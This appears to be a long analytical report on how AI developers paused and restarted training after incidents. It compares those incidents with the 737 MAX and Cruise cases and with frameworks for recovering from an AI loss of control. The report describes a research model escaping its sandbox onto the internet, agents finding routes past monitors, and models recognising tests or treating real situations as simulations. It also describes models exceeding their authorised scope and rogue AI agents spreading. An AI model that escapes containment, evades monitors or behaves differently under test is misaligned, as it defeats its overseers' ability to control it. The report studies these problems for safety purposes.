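OpenAI's next pause began when an internal research model got out of a training environment that should have had no internet access. The model exploited a configuration error and reached an outside company's chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI contained the incident and halted training and evaluation of its most capable models. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's kill switch failed.

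A wire story carried by NDTV dates the escape to 2 September, while TechSpot gives 20 September, citing OpenAI's incident report. In a later post quoted by The Tribune, OpenAI said it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which supports 20 September. The wire story probably left out the zero.

The escape came 23 days after the largest run restarted, although OpenAI has not connected the two. It did far less harm than the July attack, but it was probably a relapse, because a model in training had again looked for and found a way onto the internet.

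### The restart on 1 October

OpenAI's test for the second restart was much harder than the one in July. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of the research environment, and they succeeded. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published on 23 October, describes escapes from hardened sandboxes, new routes to the internet and communication between tasks that should have been separate. After July, OpenAI had cut many of its outside connections but kept some for services such as logging and authentication. Business Standard reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost all of these remaining services. At least some of those weaknesses probably already existed when the largest run restarted in August.

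OpenAI fixed the flaws the agents had found, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed the paused work. In the statement quoted by The Tribune, it said it had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors detecting it. This claim is honest but limited, because it does not rule out routes that take more effort or routes that the monitors would detect. If an agent used a route of the second kind, OpenAI would depend on somebody stopping the model in time.

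More importantly, the models now train without live internet access. They use a large stored collection of web pages, which OpenAI built so that training tasks could continue. An agent that misbehaves in this copy should not affect anyone outside it. Anthropic had started restricting its newer models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI restarted the work under restrictions that will last at least until it considers its other safeguards good enough.

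The company has since shortened the time it needs to stop a model. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on rules OpenAI published on 18 November, says that work now stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. For research workloads, a model must stop producing output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. At the pace of the Hugging Face attack, an agent could take about three more actions in that time. The 35 seconds start only when the instruction is given, so the delay before anyone notices a problem may matter more.

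### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI applied a similar standard to a product when it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to Astra. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026), it made this decision because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still listed it as a model the company was holding back.

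This suggests that good results do not automatically carry over to the next version. OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model and reported that it was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its scope. The decision to hold back a finished product, which costs the company sales, is also the best evidence that OpenAI's internal tests can stop a release. Customers could keep using Astra in the meantime, which must have made waiting easier.

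### Safety cases for a restart

OpenAI now wants developers to argue in writing that a training run is safe before they continue it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace these written arguments, called safety cases, to industries where accidents can be deadly. Before these incidents, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of advanced AI use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

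OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, would require "structured safety documentation" before any advanced reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not how staff or customers use the models.

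A safety case begins with a main claim, for instance that resuming a particular run will not cause serious harm outside the company. The developer divides the claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. With OpenAI's guidelines, these might be:

- *The model is unlikely to try.* Staff have removed training tasks that reward cheating, and have checked how often the model recognises that it is in a test.
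- *If it tries, it is unlikely to get out.* Recent versions of the model have attacked the sandbox and the services around it, including the stored copy of the web, and staff have closed the gaps.
- *If it gets out, somebody will stop it in time.* Monitors watch the run live, page a member of staff and pause the run automatically. Investigators can trust the records because nobody can alter them afterwards.

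Writing the claims down makes it easier to see what the argument depends on. Suppose the model has a 1 per cent chance of trying to escape during a run, the sandbox has a 1 per cent chance of failing if it does, and the monitors have a 1 per cent chance of missing the escape. If the failures are independent, the chance of an unnoticed escape is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. But a model that can escape the sandbox may also be good at avoiding the monitors. If the monitors miss half of the escapes, the chance rises to one in 20,000.

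When Anthropic tested new monitors on its own incidents, those that read a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as a simulation. Anthropic's live blocking monitors did catch the behaviour, which is a good reason to use monitors that work in different ways.

A safety case also needs someone trying to find fault with it. The team that wants to resume training will usually write the case, and it can select favourable evidence without meaning to deceive anyone. A second team with access to the same records could have the job of arguing against the restart.

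### What 3,000 clean runs would show

The evidence for a restart will include trial runs in which nothing bad happened. By the rule used above for a repaired model's answers, if there are no severe events in 3,000 independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, the developer would see about 100 severe events in its next 100,000 runs.

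The limit falls only in proportion to the number of trials. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, the developer would need about 300,000 runs without a failure. OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents running in parallel in July. With 30,000 running at once, 300,000 day-long runs would take ten days. After only 50 runs without a failure, the true rate could still be nearly 6 per cent. A score of zero, like Astra's on the honeypots, therefore means little unless the number of tests is also given.

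The runs also have to be independent. If the 3,000 runs consist of 30 tasks repeated 100 times each, and misbehaviour depends mainly on the task, the developer has effectively tested only 30 cases. As many as one in ten of all possible tasks could still provoke the behaviour. Agents that communicate with each other are not independent either, since one that starts a message board can draw in hundreds of others.

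The result is weaker still if the model can recognise tests. If it identifies 80 per cent of the trial runs as tests and behaves perfectly in them, only the other 600 runs provide evidence of how it behaves in real use. Even if all 600 are clean, they are consistent with a rate as high as 0.5 per cent, or 500 events in 100,000 runs. If the model recognises every trial, even a million clean runs would not show what it does when it believes the situation is real.

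A simulation can also make a model look worse than it is. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a test, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so roughly 30 per cent of the time, but only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is unsure how far the 30 per cent figure applies to the real world. A developer could reasonably treat such a result as a reason to keep strict containment, even if it doubts that the true rate is that high.

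Time without an incident is also a weak test. Even if OpenAI had no escapes in the 48 days from the restart on 1 October to its November post, the average rate could still be as high as one every 16 days, assuming escapes happen at random at a steady rate.

### Who judged, and what outsiders could check

In each case the developer judged its own restart or release:

| Decision | Who judged | What outsiders could check |
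|---|---|---|
| OpenAI resumes training after the two-week pause | OpenAI, without saying who gave approval | The new rules in outline |
| OpenAI restarts its largest run, 28 August | OpenAI, without saying who gave approval | The date and some results for Astra |
| Anthropic's phased return | Anthropic | The published conditions; METR can later examine the incidents |
| OpenAI restarts training, 1 October | OpenAI | A public account three weeks later, and software flaws it reported |
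| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | That the model was not on sale |

The software flaws are the only technical evidence from the October restart that outsiders can independently confirm. One was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. The Straits Times reports that Brotli's developers published a record of the flaw and released corrected versions after OpenAI reported it to them. This confirms that the red-teaming found real problems, but it doesn't show whether the red-teaming found most of them.

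OpenAI assigns responsibility more clearly for releases than for restarts. Under the Preparedness Framework, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decision. The November rules require a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. OpenAI says that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, so some could go ahead without that review. A rule that named the people who must approve a restart would make it easier to check afterwards whether the company had followed it.

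Outside experts could check more if they worked inside the company as embedded evaluators, with continuing access to its staff, models and records. Anthropic's agreement with METR comes close to this arrangement. It initially runs for eight weeks, compared with the six days that investigators spent at OpenAI in August. METR has access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it.

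Before METR's investigation had properly begun, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, while collecting transcripts for METR. The incident was in a set of transcripts that Anthropic's own search of about 141,000 had missed. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

However, METR's task at Anthropic is to investigate past incidents, not to approve restarts. An embedded evaluator could help more with a restart by seeing the test results before the decision, repeating a sample of the tests and publishing any disagreement. The evaluator would still depend on the company for access, and might become reluctant to criticise people it works with every day. Even with good access, the repairs may go unconfirmed. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring after a pilot review, and said they had not verified the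 company's fixes.

### How long to wait

Companies have good reasons to restart quickly. Safety research needs the same models and computers as other research, so a pause can delay the work that would make a restart safer. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work to the new environments first, which reduced this delay and may have been intended to. If every pause lasts for months, staff may also hesitate to call the next one.

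Competition is a more contested reason to resume. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, but it withdrew the promise in February 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes part of Anthropic's argument, that one developer's pause may not make the world safer if others carry on without strong safeguards. This is a much stronger reason for developers to coordinate than for one to resume work it can't yet contain, because its own models are then the immediate danger.

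Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that cutting data centres off from the internet would in effect require research teams to move to them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubted that the benefit would justify the burden for a company acting alone. OpenAI avoids part of that burden by using a stored copy of the web, which lets it keep the models offline without relocating the researchers.

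The case against a quick restart rests mainly on what happened at OpenAI. In July the company restarted after two days and relapsed within hours. In August it took weeks to restart and imposed far stricter rules, but in September its own agents found holes in almost every remaining connection. The people deciding also have a financial interest in resuming. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) warns that market pressure will affect how long such efforts last.

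In the same article Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues that pacing should mean taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not delaying for a fixed period. By that measure, the 11 days in September could have been better spent than a six-month pause with no testing. That depends on whether the test could have led to a refusal, and whether more time would probably have uncovered more faults.

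Developers can estimate how many flaws remain by having two teams search separately. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 flaws are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, which makes the total about 30. Together the teams have found 25, so around five remain. If both teams consist of agents running on the same model, they will tend to find the same flaws and miss the same ones, and the true number left will be higher than the estimate.

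## Boeing 737 MAX and Cruise: regaining permission to operate

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to restart their paused work, but transport companies usually have to persuade a regulator to let them resume. Boeing regained permission for its 737 MAX to fly after two of the airliners crashed within five months and killed 346 people. Cruise, which ran driverless taxis, lost its permits after one of its cars dragged an injured woman along a San Francisco street in October 2023, and it closed before getting them back.

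Neither case involved a runaway AI system. The 737 MAX's faulty software followed fixed rules, and people could ground every aircraft or park every Cruise car within days.

### The first fix for the 737 MAX

The fault was in software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, mounted higher and further forward, and in steep climbs they made the control column feel lighter than the rules allow. MCAS compensated by tilting the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It activated based on readings from a single sensor that measures the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air.

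On 29 October 2018, that sensor gave a false reading on Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed shortly after take-off from Jakarta. The false reading caused MCAS to push the nose down. Each time the pilots corrected it with a switch and let go, MCAS waited five seconds and pushed again. These movements added up until the pilots could no longer counter them with the control column.

On 7 November the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered pilots to follow a revised emergency procedure and told Boeing to work on the software. The aircraft kept flying with the old software. An FAA analysis from December 2018, which a House of Representatives committee published a year later, estimated there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the problem.

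The second MAX crash was Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which went down near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. China grounded the MAX the next day, and European regulators did so the day after that. The FAA waited until 13 March, when satellite data and wreckage linked the two accidents. Until then it had let the MAX keep flying with the main cause still in place, much as OpenAI had when it put its system back into operation on 7 July.

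### What the FAA required in 2020

The grounding lasted 20 months. In its summary of the review, the FAA (2020) lists seven problems that Boeing had to solve:

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| One faulty sensor could set off MCAS | MCAS compares two sensors and ignores them if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly | It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep |
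| Its movements could overpower the pilots | It stops while the pilots still have enough control |
| Crews struggled to recognise and handle the fault | Boeing wrote or revised eight emergency procedures, and pilots get new training |
| The warning that the sensors disagreed worked only if an airline had chosen an optional display | The warning works on every aircraft |
| A rare computer fault could also move the stabiliser | The two flight computers check each other |
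| A badly calibrated sensor had passed through a repair shop unnoticed | The shop makes a final independent check, and airlines test both sensors on every aircraft |

The FAA's 2018 order had relied on the crew to recognise the fault and react correctly. The new standard required that safe flight after any foreseeable stabiliser fault not depend on how quickly the crew carried out a procedure.

The rare computer fault had not contributed to either crash. Engineers found it because they reviewed the whole system instead of only the part that had failed. The same review led them to discover that some wiring to the stabiliser motor did not meet the rules on separation, so Boeing had to move or replace it. A quick repair of MCAS alone would probably have left both problems in service.

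More than 40 FAA staff worked full time on the review, for a total of over 60,000 hours. They flew or simulated about 50 hours of tests themselves and analysed more than 4,000 hours of Boeing's. The FAA normally lets authorised Boeing employees confirm on its behalf that many parts of a design meet the rules, but this time it made all of those findings itself. This mattered because, according to a report cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns* (2020), cost, schedule and production pressures at Boeing had compromised safety. A board of technical experts, none of whom had worked on the original approval, also checked the repairs for the FAA.

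The FAA lifted the grounding on 18 November 2020. Its *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) required airlines to complete specified changes on each existing American aircraft before its next flight, and to train their pilots. The FAA kept final approval of every new MAX for itself. Its inspectors would review each one in person, according to the agency's *737 MAX Timeline* (2020). American Airlines resumed passenger flights on the MAX on 29 December, and United and Southwest planned to follow in the new year, Law360's *Aviation Watch* reported.

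### Regulators who decided for themselves

The FAA could not order other countries to let the aircraft fly. Before the crashes, most of them would probably have accepted its decision, because it is the aviation regulator in the country where Boeing designs the aircraft. After them, several foreign regulators conducted their own reviews.

Brazil lifted its ban in November 2020 and Canada in January 2021. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approved the return on 27 January, the date of its *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021). EASA required the same changes to the aircraft as the FAA, but its rules for crews differed in two ways. Pilots could switch off a false stall warning that shook the control column, and they temporarily could not use the autopilot for certain high-precision landings. China, the first country to ground the MAX, approved the modifications in December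 2021, but its airlines did not resume passenger flights until January 2023. Trade tension with the United States may have contributed to the delay.

These reviews made the decision more credible because no regulator had to trust the FAA's judgement alone. But according to the FAA, all the authorities reviewed identical data from Boeing, so an error in that data could have misled them all. EASA and the Canadian regulator reduced this risk by running their own flight tests.

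### The door plug of January 2024

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 a few minutes after it left Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, fills an opening that some airlines use for an extra exit. Eight people had minor injuries. The blowout could have been far worse at cruising altitude, with passengers out of their seats.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found that four bolts were missing from the plug. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened it to let others repair rivets, and they closed it without putting the bolts back. Nobody recorded the removal, so nobody knew to inspect the plug afterwards. In its final report of June 2025, the board blamed Boeing for failing to give factory workers adequate training, guidance and supervision. It also criticised the FAA for not ensuring that Boeing dealt with a repeated, well-documented problem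 in how it recorded such work.

The redesigned MCAS played no part in the blowout and had caused no further crash in the three years since the aircraft's return. But the November 2020 conditions for that return concerned the aircraft, its pilots and its maintenance, and Boeing could meet all of them without changing how its factory kept records.

The FAA was still approving each new MAX itself when Boeing delivered this one in October 2023. Its inspectors could not see the bolts behind the finished cabin wall, and nothing in the paperwork gave them a reason to look. A final inspection therefore depends heavily on the company's records being honest and complete.

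The FAA's next conditions applied to the company itself. The agency capped MAX production at 38 aircraft a month and audited the factory for six weeks. The New York Times reported that Boeing failed 33 of the 89 checks. The FAA did not raise the cap to 42 until October 2025. A few weeks earlier, it had begun letting Boeing approve some individual aircraft again, in alternating weeks with FAA inspectors. An AI developer that had repaired one model could, like Boeing in 2020, have a sound product but still have the habits that produced the faulty one.

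### The collision in San Francisco

Cruise, which was majority-owned by General Motors, needed permission from two California agencies to operate. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) judged whether its cars were safe, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulated its passenger service. On 10 August 2023 the CPUC (2023) allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any time of day. The collision happened less than eight weeks later.

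Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause of the incident, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what the company had told officials. It filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) in January 2024 (Cruise, 2024).

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October, a Nissan driven by a human hit a woman who was crossing against a red light and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but struck her at about 18.6 miles per hour. Exponent concluded that a careful human driver would probably have hit her too.

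The car stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then drove on for about 20 feet with the woman underneath, reaching 7.7 miles per hour. A careful human driver would not have done this. The car's sensors had lost track of her just before the impact, and the software classified it as a side collision, after which the car was meant to pull over to clear the road. It was already in the outermost lane, but because of a map error the software did not detect this.

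The software never detected the person under the car. The car finally stopped because one wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, which the software treated as a mechanical fault.

### What regulators saw

Cruise staff met with officials several times the next day. By then, the company had a 45-second video showing the dragging, and more than 100 employees knew what had happened. Staff planned to play the video, let it "speak for itself" and then answer questions, and none of them brought up the dragging unprompted.

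| Audience | What they saw or heard on 3 October | When they received the full video |
|---|---|---|
| Federal road safety agency (NHTSA) | Video over a poor connection, no mention of dragging | The same day |
| DMV | Video over a poor connection, no mention of dragging | Ten days later |
| CPUC | A phone call, no mention of dragging | 19 October |
| San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments | The full video, several times | They saw it in the meeting |
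| Journalists | A video that stopped before the Cruise car hit the woman | Not from Cruise in the days that followed |

The city officials immediately noticed the second movement and asked about it. The DMV says it learned of the dragging only from another government agency. A Cruise employee later said he had offered to play the video for the CPUC, but the CPUC's analyst said the employee had not.

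Some of the employees who briefed officials had not watched the full video, just as the people leading OpenAI's repair on 5 July lacked information that colleagues had. But ignorance does not explain everything, because senior staff continued to give journalists incomplete information after they knew about the dragging. They were preoccupied with correcting early news stories that blamed Cruise for the first impact. Quinn Emanuel also found some evidence that two senior employees were relieved that the DMV had not noticed the dragging.

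### The suspension and Cruise's repair

On 24 October 2023, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives technical and organisational grounds, including that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The suspension had no end date, but Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver. Cruise stopped operating driverless cars nationwide, and later stopped all of its driving.

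The DMV's conditions were broader than the FAA's had been for the MAX. Cruise had to explain the cause, describe the repair and show how the company had tested it. It also had to say why it had not shared complete information at first and what it had changed to prevent this from happening again.

The technical repair was quick. On 2 November Cruise recalled all 950 of its driverless systems and reported that it had developed new software that would have kept the car still after the collision. Exponent's report on the cause followed on 12 December, so investigators had explained the fault in ten weeks. The FAA's review of the MAX took much longer, but it covered a far larger system.

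Cruise reported that its chief executive and two other senior executives had left, and that nine more people left in December because of the response to the collision. It created the post of chief safety officer and accepted all of Quinn Emanuel's recommendations.

### An investigation that the company paid for

Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which interviewed 88 people and collected more than 205,000 documents. Its report blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead them. The firm could not determine which video Cruise had played to the DMV. The report is unusually critical for one that a company commissioned about itself, but the firm interviewed none of the regulators, so it heard mainly Cruise's side on the question of intent.

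The CPUC nevertheless relied on the report and, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian Dragging Incident* (2024), rejected calls for an independent investigation. Cruise had first offered to pay $75,000. The final fine of $112,500 was the maximum, according to Claims Journal (2024), at $7,500 for each of the 15 days Cruise had withheld information. In September 2024, NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty on Cruise for incomplete crash reports, according to Chapman (2024) of the Associated Press.

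In November 2024 Cruise admitted to the crime of giving NHTSA a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation, as the U.S. Attorney's Office announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The record was a written report that left out the dragging. Quinn Emanuel had attributed such omissions to lawyers who misunderstood the rules and left the reports largely to a paralegal. The admission does not prove that the employees in the 3 October meetings meant to deceive anyone, but it suggests that a regulator should not accept a company's own investigation as conclusive about what the company intended.

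Cruise paid 500,000 dollars and avoided a trial. Officials credited its prompt internal investigation and its cooperation, according to Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution*. The three official penalties totaled about 2.1 million dollars, a small sum for a company owned by General Motors and much less than the loss of its permits cost Cruise.

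### The supervised return and the closure

Cruise resumed driving in stages. In spring 2024 it began with human drivers in Arizona, then let the cars drive themselves with a safety driver on board, and later did the same in Texas. In September it announced that it would return to the San Francisco area with a handful of cars, which human drivers would use to map the roads before supervised testing began.

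General Motors announced on 10 December 2024 that it would stop funding Cruise's taxi business, after spending more than 10 billion dollars on Cruise. It cited the time and money that expansion would take, and growing competition. Waymo, Cruise's main rival in San Francisco, was by then giving more than 150,000 paid rides a week across several cities.

No regulator had made a final decision to keep Cruise off the road, so the closure does not prove that Cruise had failed to regain regulators' trust. The suspension probably still contributed, because a year without driverless rides left Cruise further behind its rival and made it harder for General Motors to justify the expense. Boeing could withstand a 20-month wait because its customers had few alternatives. It had thousands of orders for the MAX, and its only large competitor could not have filled them quickly.

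### What permission rested on

In both cases, the cause was known before operations resumed. Identifying it was necessary but not enough to regain permission to operate, as Cruise had found its fault and written a fix within a month and still remained off the road.

More likely, the DMV also demanded answers about honesty because it could not judge the cars by their record. Cruise counted the collision as its first pedestrian injury in over five million miles, but serious accidents are rare for human drivers too. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated that a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of American drivers. Five million miles without a death would be consistent with a rate about 55 times as high. A regulator in that position depends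 on the company for most of what it knows, particularly about failures. If the company withholds one failure, its other evidence becomes less credible.

Boeing had been dishonest too. In January 2021, after the aircraft had returned to service, it admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS before the crashes, and it agreed to pay 2.5 billion dollars to avoid prosecution. Full disclosure therefore can't explain why Boeing recovered and Cruise didn't. The FAA could work with a company that had misled it because the agency had the staff and legal power to check the evidence itself. California's agencies had much less capacity to examine a driverless car's software, so they had more reason to insist on candour.

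Both returns also happened in stages. Airlines could carry passengers on a 737 MAX as soon as the aircraft was modified and its pilots were trained, because the FAA had already finished its tests. Cruise, by contrast, used its stages to gather evidence, with a person in the car who could take over.

### Experiments on trust in machines

Regulators can demand evidence that a system is safe, but passengers and other users mostly cannot, and their trust does not necessarily reflect how safe the system is. Experiments with robots give some idea of how trust changes after a failure.

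In *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (2015), Paul Robinette, Ayanna Howard and Alan Wagner tested 319 people in a simulated office building. A robot first guided each participant badly, then offered to lead the way out in an emergency. It tried to win back trust with an apology, a promise to do better or an additional reason to follow it. Each could work if the robot used it when asking to be trusted again, but none worked immediately after the mistake.

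In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (2023), Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert had people work with a robot that made repeated mistakes. Apologies, explanations, promises and denials all failed to fully restore the robot's trustworthiness in the participants' eyes, and denials did worst. Cruise did not deny the dragging, but it left the public with an incomplete account for three weeks, which may have had a similar effect.

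People can also trust a machine too readily. In 2016, Robinette and colleagues put 26 people in a real building, filled a corridor with artificial smoke and set off the alarms. All 26 followed a robot, though half had watched it navigate badly a few minutes earlier. These were short experiments in which nobody had been hurt, so the results may not carry over to a machine that has killed people. They suggest that a developer should not treat returning customers as evidence that its system is safe, since those customers may only be in a hurry.

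### Why an AI model would be harder to clear

The FAA could reproduce the MCAS fault on demand by feeding a false sensor reading into a simulator. An AI model's faults are less regular, but investigators can sometimes reproduce them, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5. If a repaired version still misbehaved in about 80 per cent of replays, as the original did, it would have about a one in ten million chance (0.2^10) of behaving well ten times in a row. A few dozen replays could therefore show convincingly that a developer had greatly reduced the fault in that situation.

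It is much harder to show that the fault is confined to that situation. MCAS could only move the stabiliser, so engineers could list the ways that might go wrong and set a limit that protected the pilots in all of them. Nobody can make such a list for a general-purpose model with a command line. The closest equivalent to the limit on MCAS is a sandbox, and OpenAI's agents found weaknesses in theirs.

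Cruise's car falls somewhere between the two. It used machine learning to predict how people and vehicles would move, but engineers had specified what it should do after each kind of collision. They could replay the data from 2 October and confirm that the new software would keep the car still. The replay gave the DMV very little evidence of how the car would behave in the next unusual accident, when it might misread something else.

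An aircraft also behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, but some machines don't. Volkswagen programmed millions of diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring cars on the road, where one of them produced 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. European regulators have required road tests for new car models since 2017. AI models can recognise tests without anyone programming them to. Road tests work for cars because regulators can accept an afternoon of pollution, but they can't test a model's most dangerous behaviour in the same way, because that would mean, for example, giving a suspect model real access to a power grid to see whether it attacks.

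## The Iberian blackout and the RAND scenarios: restoring society after a wide shutdown

Society kept working while Boeing's airliners and Cruise's taxis stood idle, but it might not after a catastrophic AI incident. If an AI system had spread to computers in many countries, governments might be able to stop it only by shutting down data centres, networks or even power supplies. Recovery would then include repairing the harm the shutdown caused. Nobody has ever ordered a shutdown like that, so the most useful evidence about recovering from one is the blackout that hit Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025.

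### Gruetzemacher's classes of response

Gruetzemacher's May 2026 framework deals directly with this case and divides recoverable incidents into two kinds. In an adversarial loss of control, an AI system deliberately works against the people trying to stop it. An accidental loss of control happens without such opposition. For example, trading programs could react to each other faster than anyone can follow, or a society could rely on AI for so long that its people forget how to run things themselves.

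For accidental incidents, he recommends circuit breakers, automatic cut-offs like the ones that halt stock trading in a crash, which engineers install in advance and design to reset quickly. For adversarial incidents, he recommends escalation, in which officials authorise increasingly severe measures one at a time and keep each in force until they have verified that the threat is gone.

Both kinds of incident have three classes of severity:

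| Class | What the response interrupts | Measures in an accidental incident | Measures in an adversarial incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A single data centre at most | Automatic kill switches, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems |
| 1 | Important parts of computing, networks or robotics | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks | Network shutdowns, denying the AI computing power |
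| 2 | Critical infrastructure on a wide scale | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Cutting power and production, despite catastrophic harm to people |

The Hugging Face incident would be Class 0, because the two companies ended it without touching anyone else's infrastructure.

Gruetzemacher suggests moving up a class of measures when the damage from the incident exceeds roughly what the next class would cause. This is sensible in principle but hard to apply, because the cost of a shutdown depends on how long it lasts. Suppose cutting off a country's networks costs 5 billion dollars a day. The shutdown would cost 10 billion dollars if neutralisation took two days, and 210 billion if it took six weeks. Officials would have to decide without knowing how long it would take. Waiting for the damage to reach a threshold could also be a mistake if the damage was doubling every day. It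 would be better to compare the cost of a shutdown with the harm it was likely to prevent.

Officials may also be unable to tell which kind of incident they are facing, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that he does not explain how they could. A quick reset is right for an accident but dangerous against an adversary, so it would be safer to assume an adversary until the evidence indicated an accident.

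### Why containment has to outlast the threat

Gruetzemacher's rule that responders should neutralise the AI before lifting containment matters most after a wide shutdown. A government that reconnected its data centres too early would have disrupted society without gaining anything, and the AI might have learned from the attempt.

After an accident, neutralisation might only mean switching off whatever let the programs coordinate, but an adversarial system could be much harder to remove. Gruetzemacher imagines one that leaves dormant copies on ordinary people's devices, ready to restart once restrictions ease. As the reinfection calculation for Hugging Face showed, one missed copy can matter a great deal if it can spread.

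Gruetzemacher also says that containment alone is enough for recovery to begin. This seems to contradict the rest of his argument, but the two are consistent if the authorities replace one form of containment with another. If they had stopped the AI by cutting the power, they could disconnect the networks before turning the power back on. Homes and hospitals would have electricity again, and any surviving copies of the AI would still be isolated from each other. Replacing the computers and network equipment completely would be the surest method, but Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would do this unless the damage had come close to threatening humanity's survival.

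Machines returning to service should start in what he calls a safe mode, a restricted state for running diagnostics, and stay there until staff have verified that the threat is gone. He suggests that AI data centres may need their own version, which might, for instance, let staff inspect stored files but prevent any large model from running. The software for this, like the images used in a rebuild, would have to be stored where the AI could never have altered it.

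Gruetzemacher also argues that recovery should be judged by more than speed. A good recovery keeps legitimate government going and leaves people able to change course later, so restoring the infrastructure while concentrating power would be inadequate. For example, a government might restore its networks within a month by handing them to the only company with clean systems, then find that it could never take them back. The framework has no test for how much choice has to survive. Planners could make this more concrete by asking whether elections will go ahead on time, whether emergency powers have an end date and whether a different supplier could take over each restored service.

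### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour RAND exercise on such a crisis, in which participants played the senior officials who advise the president on national security. RAND ran the exercise four times, starting in spring 2025, with 50 participants in total. Seventeen were current or former US government officials, and the others were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

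The exercise began with a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, participants learned that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun to take over factories.

Participants' choices depended mostly on whom they blamed for the attack. If China was responsible, they wanted to confront it, but if a rogue AI was, they needed China's help to lock down networks. They could not easily do both, so they looked for steps that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

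In all four runs, participants wanted to shut down the systems most at risk and leave the rest running, but they doubted that the government could. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable, and private companies would have to do much of the work. They were also unsure how the shutdowns would affect the economy and the public. This is a serious problem for recovery, because a government that can't shut down part of a system has to shut down and then restore the whole system.

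Participants in every run also wanted backup systems for essential services such as finance, food and health care, since the existing ones might be too damaged to repair easily. One group realised that the AI had probably compromised the phone and data networks they would use to coordinate the response. Two groups discussed what the public should do. Some participants thought civilians might help by destroying dangerous machines, while others warned that civilians could destroy equipment needed to end the crisis.

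Smith and colleagues present these results as an initial view, and the exercise offers only limited evidence about recovery. It ended a week after the attack, while the AI was still spreading, so nobody had to decide what to switch back on. RAND also wrote the scenario, so the exercise is not evidence of how far a real AI would spread.

### The damage each global option would leave

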